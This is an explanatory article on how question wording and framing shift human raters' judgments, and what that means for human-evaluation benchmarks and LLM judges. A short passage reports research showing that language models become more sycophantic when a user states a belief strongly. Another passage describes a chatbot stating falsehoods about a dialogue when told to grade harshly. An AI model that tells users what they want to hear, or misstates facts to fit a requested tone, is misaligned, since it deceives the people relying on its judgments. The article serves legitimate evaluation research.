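# Framing effects on human raters and the reliability of human evaluation benchmarks

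## Human raters, frames and benchmarks

A framing effect is a change in a person's judgment caused by the wording of a question or the description around it, while the thing being judged stays the same. Psychologists have studied such effects for more than four decades, at first in choices about money and human lives. They now also matter in testing AI systems, because much of that testing relies on human judgment. Researchers ask people to score a system's answers and then use the scores as the standard for other systems, so any framing effect on the scores also affects the standard.

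Suppose a woman reads the transcript of a long conversation between a man and a chatbot. A researcher asks her, "How would you rate this man's reasoning, from 1 to 10?" and she gives it a 6. Later the researcher shows her the same transcript and asks, "His reasoning is remarkable, isn't it? How would you rate it, from 1 to 10?" and she gives it an 8. The woman is the rater, and the man's reasoning, as the transcript records it, is the target. Each question is a frame, as is any description that comes with the target. Her framing shift is her score under one frame minus her score under the other, here 8 − 6 = +2.

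The shift may not go in the expected direction. In *How Grok's flattery offended me and how that led to a pilot*, Corbinuw describes a small test of this sort in which one person scored a conversation lower after a flattering question than after a neutral one, while another's score rose by five points. A shift of +2 also doesn't prove that the question caused it, because people who answer an identical question twice often give two different numbers. This repeat noise must be measured separately.

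### How ratings become a benchmark

A human evaluation benchmark is a set of items with human judgments that researchers use to score models. Such datasets are common enough that Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) could collect 20 existing language datasets with human annotations and test how well 11 models reproduced the annotations.

Tiwari (2026) built a simple benchmark in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. It has 100 questions, 20 each on facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. GPT-2, a very small language model, answered each question three times under different settings, producing 300 responses. Nine people scored every response from 0 to 100, and Tiwari used the mean of their scores as the reference answer for that response. A combined judgment like this, whether a mean, median or majority vote, is called a pooled label. Two other language models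 then scored the same responses against a written rubric. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Tiwari compared the judges' scores with the pooled labels.

Other projects put far more work into the instructions. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, the team drafted a guideline with scales and worked examples, and experts in the field revised it. Two annotators then labelled a pilot set independently. The team reviewed their disagreements, rewrote the guideline and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable. The main labelling began after that, with experts settling any remaining disputes. This is careful practice, but it also means that the annotators share one reading of the instructions and that their agreement was reached under a frame the team had adjusted until people agreed.

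Raw agreement with human labels can make a judge model look more reliable than it is. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with images and software tools, three annotators marked 100 recorded runs as pass or fail, and the majority passed 44 of them. One judge model agreed with the majority on 86 runs. A separate judge, for the simulated user's side of the conversation, agreed with its single human annotator on 77 of 100 runs. That annotator had passed 90 runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. Researchers therefore prefer statistics that correct for chance, such as kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa for the user judge was 0.142.

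Pooling raters' labels also changes the result. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with each of three human coders, then with the label that at least two of them chose. Agreement was higher with the majority label, by an average of 0.08 on a chance-corrected scale, though the texts and the models' answers were the same. A majority vote removes much of what is peculiar to individual coders, but not an influence that affects all of them. If a flattering question adds two points to every rater's score, the mean also rises by two points, and this shared part of the change is the common shift. If the question adds two points for half the raters and subtracts two for the rest, the mean stays the same even though every score has changed.

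### Three things that go by the name of framing

In the classic example of a framing effect, two wordings describe the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. C and D have the same outcomes as A and B respectively, but only 22% chose C, and 78% chose D.

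Different people answered the two versions, so these percentages measure a difference between groups and don't show how framing shifted any one person's choice. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, add that the reversal persists when the same respondents answer both versions within a few minutes, and that people are typically puzzled when they see their own conflicting answers. Such answers violate invariance, the principle that someone who recognises two descriptions as equivalent when seeing them together should make the same choice when seeing them separately.

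Whether the two descriptions are equivalent depends on how the reader interprets the numbers, though. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, describe an earlier experiment by Mandel in which the usual effect appeared among people who took "200" to mean "at least 200" but not among those who took it as an exact figure. "At least 200 saved" and "at least 400 dead" describe different programmes, and a person may reasonably prefer the first. Mandel and Kapler therefore added the word "exactly" to their own version.

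Studies of AI evaluation also compare equivalent wordings. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) asks LLM judges opposite forms of the same question, such as whether a response is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A judge that answers yes to both contradicts itself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human preferences that developers use to train models, describes a small survey in which each participant rated two versions of a prompt with the same meaning but different wording. Unlike the original disease problem, this design can measure the framing shift for each participant.

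A leading or flattering question hints at an answer. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, give the example "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?", which assumes that A is more fluent. A neutral version would ask how the two compare in fluency. The example is invented, and the paper does not measure how much it would change ratings. Raters may also work out from the instructions which system the researcher built, and then favour it to be helpful. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Schoch and colleagues sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human evaluation, 8 reported the questions that raters had answered. Readers of the other 43 cannot tell whether the wording was leading.

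The third use of the word concerns what raters are told about the source. If a note says that a prize-winning author wrote an essay, the rater will expect more of it than if the note says a beginner did. Schoch and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Dell and colleagues in which people who knew that their interviewer had developed one of the systems on show were more likely to say they preferred it, even when it was the worse one. That result probably reflects both higher expectations of the interviewer's system and politeness.

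The meaning of a shift in scores depends on the type of framing. Two truly equivalent wordings give a rater the same information, so a rater who scores them differently is inconsistent. A note about the author may be real evidence, for instance about whether a medical claim is likely to be right, so adjusting the score somewhat in response can be reasonable. Leading questions fall somewhere in between, since a rater might treat the hint as information or might only want to please.

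### Requests to be generous or harsh

A teacher who gives an essay 9 under lenient marking and 5 under strict marking has applied two standards, as asked, without changing her mind about the essay. The same goes for AI models. AI4RA's *LLM as a Judge* describes an LLM judge that separated good work from mediocre work more sharply, and found flaws it had missed before, once it was instructed to be a strict critic. Corbinuw reports that the chatbot Grok scored a dialogue 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it like a teacher, and 4 out of 10 when asked to be maximally critical. The 5.5-point drop is large, but on its own it may only reflect Grok following instructions.

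Complying with a stricter standard can explain a lower grade, but not a change in the facts. In the harsh verdict, Grok wrote that the user had no real interest in technical details, although the dialogue contained a technical exchange about cosmology.

With human raters, it is harder to tell whether a question's wording changes the standard they are being asked to apply. "His reasoning is remarkable, isn't it?" contains no instruction to be generous, but a rater may well take it as one. An experimenter who wants to study inconsistency has to hold the requested standard fixed, for example by telling raters to use the same scale in the same way whatever the question's tone. Otherwise, a shift after a flattering question could mean that the rater's opinion of the target changed or that the rater was trying to please the person asking.

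### Four criteria from survey research

Survey researchers have long experience with wording. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, May 2026), a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) names four criteria for judging AI tools in their field.

Validity is whether the tool does the intended task rather than one that resembles it. If a model stands in for survey respondents, its answers should resemble those of real people in the population, not plausible stereotypes. Performance is how well the tool does the task by some stated measure. If a model sorts open-ended answers into categories, a researcher might compare its choices with those of human coders on the same answers.

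Reliability is whether the same process gives the same substantive results when someone repeats it under the same conditions. The task force's example is a model that classifies new survey responses every week. If its classifications drift while the prompt and model version stay fixed, an analyst could mistake the drift for a change in public opinion. Sensitivity is how much results vary when the researcher makes a small, reasonable change, such as rewording the prompt or using another model.

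The task force had AI tools in mind, but the distinction between reliability and sensitivity also applies to people. Asking a rater the identical question again tests reliability by measuring repeat noise. Asking it in a different but defensible way tests sensitivity, including sensitivity to framing. Good results on the first test are weak evidence of good results on the second. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, ran both tests on seven language models that labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Median kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same task and 0.76 when the task design changed, for instance when the model received six tweets at a time instead of one. The two figures use slightly different versions of kappa, so the gap is approximate. Median agreement between the models and the majority label of human annotators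 was 0.54.

### Consistency is not agreement with people

A model can score responses consistently yet agree only weakly with people, as both judges in Tiwari's benchmark did. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% of responses, but its correlation with the mean human score was 0.275, and it scored responses 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same score each time for 92.3% of responses and reached a correlation of 0.340.

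Both are small models, but larger models show the gap too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models of early 2026. They point out that a judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had repeatability above 0.95, yet their choices depended noticeably on which answer came first. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of answers, kappa between the judges and the human labels ranged from 0.38 to 0.51.

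Part of that shortfall may come from the human preferences rather than the judges, since preferences vary from person to person and perhaps from question to question. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at 0.51, but reached 0.84 on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct.

Tiwari's nine raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, but they all scored under a single procedure. Their agreement is good evidence that another group of similar raters, given the same task, would produce much the same reference scores. The study did not test whether the nine raters would have kept their scores after a flattering question.

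## Four views of what human judgments can be a benchmark for

Tiwari's nine raters scored every answer under one procedure, and researchers disagree about how much this limits the scores' use as a benchmark. Some only want to know which of two systems is better, and for that a panel answering one fixed question may be enough. Others think pooling the scores discards the most useful part of the data, the disagreement between raters. Survey researchers treat any answer as partly a result of how the question was asked. Others would test a model's consistency without assuming that human scores are correct. A researcher can hold several of these views, since they suit different tasks.

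### The average of a panel is a sound reference

One person's rating is a poor measurement. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same items again after a short interval. But these errors raise ratings about as often as they lower them, so averaging enough ratings cancels most of the error.

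Averaging does not remove a shift that affects every rating. Supporters of averaging reply that this often makes no difference, because every system is rated with the same question. Suppose chatbot A deserves a 6 and chatbot B deserves a 7, and a flattering question adds two points to every score. The panel's scores of 8 and 9 are both too high, but B is still one point ahead, so a developer choosing between them will choose correctly.

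*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) used human judgments of more than 70,000 items as a reference, collected in a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. Where the original instructions to the human raters were available, the team gave the models the same instructions and compared their answers with the raters' answers. For some of the datasets with several judgments per item, the team also estimated a ceiling based on how well one person's answers agree with the group's pooled answers.

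The ceiling makes a model's score easier to interpret. On QAGS, a dataset of judgments about whether summaries are faithful to their source, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 against a ceiling of 0.74, so it agreed with the panel about as well as a single member did. On the categorical questions in Topical Chat, a dataset of conversations, its kappa was 0.05 against a ceiling of 0.58. For ratings of recipes, its correlation with the pooled scores was 0.78, above the human ceiling of 0.65. A model can exceed the ceiling because individual people's ratings are noisy, and a consistent model may follow the average more closely than a typical person does.

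The best evidence that rankings stay stable when judges disagree comes from research on search engines. Researchers compare search engines on a fixed set of queries and documents, using people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared rankings of systems based on different sets of human judgments. The judgments differed substantially, but the rankings were very similar. A slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?*, gives two reasons. Each system's score is an average over many queries, and most queries have a core set of documents that nearly everyone considers relevant. Search engines tend to rank these core documents above the marginal ones that people disagree about.

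In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the test under harder conditions. They used 43 queries from 2019, with four grades of relevance instead of two and no description of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics judged the passages again, with two judges per query. Kappa between the original and new judges ranged from only 0.17 to 0.28 across groups of queries.

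The rankings of systems still agreed well, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.9. To calculate tau, a researcher takes every pair of systems and checks whether both sets of judgments put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means 95% of pairs kept their order. So raters who often disagree about single passages can still produce nearly the same ranking.

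These experiments, however, replaced the judges but kept the same question. The defence of rankings assumes that a question affects every system equally, which isn't always true. If the flattering question adds two points to chatbot A but nothing to chatbot B, the scores become 8 and 7 and the order reverses. Adding raters only makes the wrong order look more certain. Elangovan and colleagues describe people's tendency to believe text that is easy to read, which is a likely cause of such errors. When raters score accuracy from 1 to 5, a fluent system may gain more than a clumsy one that makes fewer mistakes.

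Even in the search experiment, Parry and colleagues found that systems built on large language models, or trained on their outputs, could change rank sharply under the new judgments, often for the worse. The team also scored its own human judges as if they were search engines. The judges scored about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leading systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. Above the judges' score, a higher score may only mean that a system has learned the preferences of the original judges. The ranking is therefore least reliable among the best systems, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

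Another difficulty is that when models are themselves the raters, as in JUDGE-BENCH, a different but equally sensible task could change which model appears closest to people. In the tweet-labelling experiment by Reiter and colleagues, putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share of tweets that three models labelled as hate speech and lowered it for the other four.

Careful design can prevent part of the problem. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the systems so that none always comes first, and splitting long answers into single facts that raters can check one at a time. But good design doesn't prove that the remaining errors are equal across systems. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may agree simply because similar biases affect both, and that researchers may need to check the human raters as well. *STABLEVAL* (2026) notes that few existing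 approaches aim directly at rankings that stay stable when raters vary. For now, the case for the averaged panel is strongest when the systems clearly differ in quality and the wording favours none of them.

### Disagreement is information

Pooling assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters who miss it have made a mistake. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject this assumption for most questions about meaning. They asked people to name the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. One sentence said that gadolinium agents given to patients with kidney failure "show signs of" the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators thought it described a cause and others a side effect. Both readings are reasonable, and even experts had trouble telling which one such a sentence expressed.

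Disagreement among raters can show that a sentence is vague. For example, one sentence says that antibiotics are the first treatment for signs of typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another says that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. Some people chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". A single label for each sentence would hide this vagueness.

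Aroyo and Welty also distrust longer instructions, the usual remedy for disagreement. In their experience, detailed guidelines raise agreement without raising quality, because they force people to give answers they don't believe. One guideline from 2002 required annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in the US capital in a sentence about her leaving it. ShiJianBench, whose team rewrote its guideline until annotators agreed, is open to the same criticism, at least where its questions have more than one reasonable answer.

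Recording the spread of answers takes more raters than most projects use. In the medical task, the distribution settled at about 15 to 20 people per sentence, while many datasets have one to three. Replacing the crowd with experts didn't solve the problem. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. They sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was medically true, even though the sentence didn't express it, whereas non-experts read more literally.

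Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the name "human label variation" to disagreement between answers that are all plausible. It can come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain rater, a real difference of opinion or a question with several correct answers. Plank contrasts it with error, such as a slip of attention. A majority label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", where people agree closely, but much less sense for "Is this comment toxic?" Replies in everyday conversation can also lack one clear label. When someone asks if everything is okay and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", it's unclear whether the answer is yes or no.

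If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the pooled label is "toxic". A model that gives a 60% probability of toxicity then gets no more credit than one that gives 99%, although 60% matches the raters' split. Plank therefore wants researchers to publish every rater's labels and to compare models with both the majority label and the full distribution of answers. Plank also helped create JUDGE-BENCH, which kept individual judgments wherever they were available.

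Pooling labels can also affect whose opinion counts. A phrase may be acceptable in one social group and offensive in another. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested on pooled labels may learn to repeat the majority's view. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they call the habit of treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap".

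The same problem affects the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of these cases. If both figures hold, more than a fifth of all the examples contain disagreement that would remain even if raters made no errors. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings.

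However, it is hard to tell a thoughtful minority from a careless one. If two raters in ten call a seemingly harmless comment toxic, they may have noticed something the others missed or clicked the wrong button. A researcher who accepts every answer as a valid point of view cannot count any model as wrong, but Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

Raters who agree about the target may still interpret the question differently. Parry and colleagues' queries included "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". One judge imagined a patient's worried brother or sister who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and only needed the connection between them. Their judgments of the passages barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.06. Much of this disagreement probably came from the short query and would have shrunk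 if the searcher had explained what they wanted.

Supporters of label variation have ways to find careless raters. Aroyo and Welty first remove the most unclear sentences from the calculation, so that nobody is penalised for getting a batch with many of them. They then flag people who regularly disagree with the crowd and don't agree with any other individual. The second condition helps distinguish raters who click at random from those with an unusual but coherent view, who are likely to agree with someone else.

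Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a more formal answer. In the simpler version of their model, each item has one true answer, and a rater's label is the sum of four parts:

label = true answer + difficulty of the item + the rater's lasting tendencies + passing noise

Difficult items cause errors among all raters. Errors also come from raters' lasting tendencies, such as a lack of medical training or a habit of preferring one label, and from passing noise, such as tiredness and distraction. In a second version, the true answer can differ from rater to rater. Chew and colleagues provide a test of which version fits a set of labels better, so a researcher can check whether pooling suits a task before pooling the labels.

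None of the four parts represents the wording of the question. If all raters answer the same version, any effect of the wording that they share gets mixed in with the true answer, and keeping every rater's label doesn't help separate the two.

### A rating is partly a product of the question

Survey researchers have long doubted that people hold ready-made opinions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that the evidence makes it increasingly hard to believe the usual assumption that surveys passively measure existing attitudes. People often change their answers when an interviewer repeats a question, and they react to the order of the options and to wording changes that don't alter the substance. On this view, a woman rating a man's reasoning may have no number in mind until she is asked, and she then forms one based partly on the question itself.

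Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, describes a famous example from 1941. Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow such speeches, but in the second, only 54% would forbid them.

Moore (2012), in *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*, reports two more recent polls about new bicycle lanes in New York City. One asked whether the lanes were good because cycling is greener and healthier or bad because they leave less room for cars, and found 59% in favour and 35% against. The other asked people whether they favoured the lanes, opposed them or had no opinion, and found 23% in favour, 21% against and 56% with no opinion. Because the first question supplied arguments and the second made it easy to have no opinion, it's impossible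 to say how much each difference contributed. But newspapers that each saw only one of the polls would have told their readers quite different things.

Schoch and colleagues brought this concern to the evaluation of AI-written text. They describe three ways in which a question could bias raters, including leading them towards one system and revealing what the researcher hopes to find. In one of their invented examples, a developer's system ends every sentence with a full stop, and the instructions mention that full stops are more formal than exclamation marks. Raters then know which sentences the researcher expects them to call formal, and paid raters have an extra reason to give the expected answer.

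Their remaining concern is anchoring, the tendency to judge things by comparison with whatever one saw first. A developer who has spent months reading one system's output may pick examples for the instructions that resemble it. Raters then treat those examples as the standard for good writing, which unintentionally favors the developer's system.

Schoch and colleagues propose that every study should include a human evaluation statement. It would give the type, exact wording and order of the questions, the rating scale, and how many questions each person answered. It would define the quality being rated, since one team may call "fluency" what another calls "naturalness". It would also describe the raters, how the researchers recruited them and how much they paid them. Until such reporting is normal, Schoch and colleagues advise readers to be sceptical of studies that leave out the wording.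 A statement doesn't correct a biased question, but it lets another team repeat the study with a better one.

If the question partly creates the answer, one might conclude that researchers can get whatever survey results and human ratings they want. Moore accused the sociologist Howard Schuman of coming close to this position, and at first called it "nihilism". Moore argued that pollsters have to publish percentages and need advice on which wording gives the more realistic picture. No one can give that advice if both bicycle polls are equally untrustworthy.

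Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, rejects the charge. He tries to avoid both survey fundamentalism, the view that the numbers are a literal picture of public opinion, and survey cynicism, the view that they are worthless. He argues that a single reasonable question is better than no evidence, and that two versions are better still because each adds something about what people think.

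Schuman did this himself when a medical research society asked the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, which he directed, to measure public support for using animals from pounds in experiments. He agreed on the condition that an opponent help write the questionnaire. The two sides settled nearly all of the wording. In two cases they couldn't agree, so Schuman gave each side's version to a different part of the sample. One change of wording made little difference, but the other had a clear effect, and the two sides had to decide how to interpret and report it.

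In the 1980s Schuman advised researchers to rely on changes over time and differences between groups rather than on single percentages. A poll may give the wrong level of support for bicycle lanes but still correctly show that support rose, or that younger people like the lanes more. Eleanor Singer objected, in an exchange that Moore quotes, that a trend still depends on one particular way of measuring. Schuman answered that, across hundreds of experiments, relationships had proved much more robust than single percentages. This is close to the argument that rankings of AI systems remain reliable even when the question is biased.

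Schuman's earlier work shows that this robustness has limits. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, tested whether changes to a question altered how people's answers related to their education. Adding a middle option or formally balancing the alternatives mostly changed only the percentages. But the relationship could change when they replaced agree-or-disagree statements with a forced choice, replaced open questions with closed ones, or altered the tone of a word. The result on tone is the most worrying for AI evaluation, because a flattering question differs from a neutral one mainly in tone.

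Wording effects also vary with the population. In the 1970s, Schuman and Presser found that 65.8% of Americans would allow a speech against religion, and 71.7% would allow the speaker "the freedom" to give one. For *Lack of replication or generalization?* (2022), Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States and four other countries but not in the other six, and Silber and colleagues link the difference to how much each culture values freedom. The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" also varies. In a 1989 American survey about a speech by a communist, the figures were 34% and 35%. Frankovic adds that differences of ten points or more are the exception. A researcher can't assume that a new wording will have a large effect on a new panel, or no effect.

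### Consistency means the same answer to equivalent questions

Researchers can detect an inconsistency without knowing the right answer. If a rater repeatedly gives the man's reasoning a 6 under one wording and an 8 under another that means the same thing, something is wrong, whatever score the reasoning deserves. Such ratings violate the principle of invariance, which Kahneman and Tversky applied to choices. Researchers who use this principle to test AI models don't need human judgments as an answer key. They can test people the same way and compare the results with the models', but the human results aren't a target for the models.

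Reiter and colleagues treat their human majority label as a measure of performance, not as the truth, because hate speech and offensive language have no agreed gold standard. To study sensitivity, they reanalyse 44,900 human ratings of their 3,000 tweets. An earlier team had collected these ratings using five versions of the task. Reiter and colleagues can therefore measure how much results change with the task, for both people and models, without deciding who labelled the tweets correctly.

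Another example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models the same content in different forms. Models were more sycophantic when the user said "I am convinced" than "I believe", and a plain statement produced less sycophancy than either. "I believe" also had a stronger effect than "the user believes". Comparing the forms didn't require humans to rate each reply, but an LLM judge scored the replies, and it may itself be subject to framing effects.

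Some researchers don't think models should be immune to framing. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 sentences from product reviews and added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. Five people then labeled each combined text positive or negative. One example begins, "Given the price, I can't complain at all. However ..." Four of the five people called it negative. A model that called it positive because the original sentence was unchanged would have misunderstood the review.

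Lior and colleagues leave open whether developers should preserve or reduce human-like responses to framing, and suggest that it depends on the use. An encouraging tone may help a student or someone in distress. In hiring, legal advice or financial forecasting, an answer that changes with superficial phrasing is a fairness problem. Their definition of framing is broad, though, and includes adding information. The clause about poor quality tells the reader something new, so changing one's verdict after reading it doesn't violate invariance. Separating the two cases removes much of the apparent conflict, because a model should respond to new information roughly as a sensible person would, but not to a mere change of wording.

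The remaining problem is deciding which changes in wording leave the meaning intact. Frankovic suggests that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", though the two seem equivalent, and that "allow" may imply approval. A model that answers the two questions differently may be inconsistent, or it may be correctly picking up a difference in meaning. A person usually has to decide whether the wordings are equivalent, so the test still relies, at an earlier stage, on the human judgment it was supposed to avoid.

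Its role there is narrower, however. Before anyone scores a target, researchers can show people two wordings side by side, ask whether the two mean the same thing, and discard the pairs that people dispute. Schuman's approach of letting opponents write the questions together would also work, since a wording that both sides accept as fair is a better starting point than one the researcher chose alone.

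A model that gives every piece of reasoning a 7 passes the invariance test perfectly without separating good reasoning from bad. A researcher also needs evidence that the model can tell them apart, and for subjective qualities that evidence usually comes from people. Invariance can therefore replace human scores as the standard of consistency, but not as a check on whether the model's scores mean anything.

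### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement between these views depends on facts researchers can measure, such as the size of the common shift. If a leading question moves the average rating by a tenth of a point, a team that wants to rank chatbots can ignore it. If it moves the average by two points, the team can't take the scores at face value, and the ranking is reliable only if the shift is about the same for every chatbot. The team would then need to ask its question in several ways, as survey researchers recommend.

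It also matters whether framing shifts raters in different directions or only by different amounts. The average shows an effect if every rater's score rises, even if some rise by one point and others by three, but the shifts can cancel if half the scores rise and half fall. A supporter of averaging could welcome this because the reference score stayed the same. Someone who values disagreement would object that the average hides a real difference between people, and that a panel with a different mix of raters would have produced a different average.

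Whether people are a good standard for consistency also depends on how consistent they are. If human raters' scores vary much less across equivalent wordings than models' scores do, it makes sense to hold models to the human level. If people are no more consistent than models, matching them would be a weak achievement, and models could reasonably be expected to do better.

A final question is whether researchers can repair a human reference once they know it is disputed. They could recruit more raters, keep every individual label, or average over several wordings, and each remedy suits a different fault. More raters reduce noise but not a shift the raters share. Using several wordings can reveal such a shift, but it doesn't establish which wording was the right one to ask.

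## How far framing moves the average human judgment

Most framing experiments give each wording to a different group of people and compare the groups' average answers. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, the difference between the averages is an estimate of the common shift. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary around their average. They call the result Cohen's d:

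d = (average under one frame − average under the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings of a man's reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of 0.5 means that the frame moved the average by one point.

### Two descriptions of the same facts

In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", two descriptions of the same meat. The "75% lean" label earned better ratings, but the gap shrank when people tasted the beef. Levin and Gaeth explain this by assuming that people average the label with whatever else they know. Suppose people would rate the beef 8 based on the lean label alone and 4 based on the fat label alone. If they would rate it 6 on taste alone,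 and taste counts for three quarters of the judgment, the ratings become 6.5 and 5.5, and the gap falls from four points to one. By the same logic, a leading question should matter less to a rater who has read a whole conversation than to one who has only skimmed it.

Framing can change people's judgments even when the two numbers are identical. Levin, Schnittjer and Thee (1988), in *Information framing effects in social and personal decisions*, told some people that a new medical treatment had a 50% success rate and others that it had a 50% failure rate. The first group rated the treatment as more effective and was more willing to recommend it, including to close family. Framing can also affect what people think a product is worth. *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing* mentions an earlier experiment in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents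 more per pound than "20% fat" beef.

In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) describes these effects as robust but knows of no meta-analysis that gives their overall size. Some other types of framing have very little effect. For example, meta-analyses of health campaigns find very small and mostly insignificant differences between messages that stress the benefits of doing something and messages that stress the drawbacks of not doing it.

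The meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same outcomes either positively, for instance as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. When different people saw the two versions, the average effect was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). When the same people saw both, it was 0.67. The second figure uses a different standard deviation, that of people's individual shifts, so the higher value doesn't mean the effect is stronger within a person.

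The 0.50 is probably too high. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, and a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues plotted the size of each effect against the precision of the study and found few small studies with small effects and many results right at the threshold of significance. They then used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the plot is symmetrical. This added 93 studies and lowered the average to d = 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

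This correction assumes that the plot is lopsided because studies went unpublished. If small studies found bigger effects for some other reason, such as stronger wording, the correction is too large. McDonald and colleagues settle on roughly a quarter to half of a standard deviation. In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, that is half a point to one point.

Individual experiments vary widely around this average. The variance that McDonald and colleagues report, before correcting for publication bias, implies that about 95% of true effects lie between −0.1 and 1.1. So one pair of wordings may have no effect while another moves the average judgment by a full standard deviation. Participant type explains little of this variation, since effects were similar for students and non-students, and for people tested online and in person. The original disease problem produced a somewhat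 larger effect than other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46), and 207 of the 243 effect sizes come from that problem or a close variant. The meta-analysis is therefore much better evidence about this kind of choice than about ratings on a scale.

### When the description leaves something out

The disease problem has a flaw that inflates its framing effect. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 survivors, whereas the description of the gamble covers every outcome. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much this matters with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices between a certain option and a gamble, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all framed as either gains or losses.

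With the usual incomplete descriptions, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the outcomes were described as gains and 47.5% of the time when they were described as losses. This gap of 23.7 percentage points is about half the one Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981. With complete descriptions, such as "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved", the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. The gap shrank by more than half, to 9.9 points, but was still far too large to attribute to chance. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, though they typically had fewer than 100 participants.

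DeKay also varied which half of the outcome a description left out, and this moved choices much more than the words "saved" and "die" did. With the options restated in the original problem's numbers, people choosing between "200 people are saved" and "2/3 chance that no people are saved" took the gamble in 11.3% of choices. Others, choosing between "400 people die" and "1/3 chance that no people die", took it in 82.3%. All four statements are true of the same two programmes. Other combinations reversed the usual effect, so that people gambled more often on gains than on losses.

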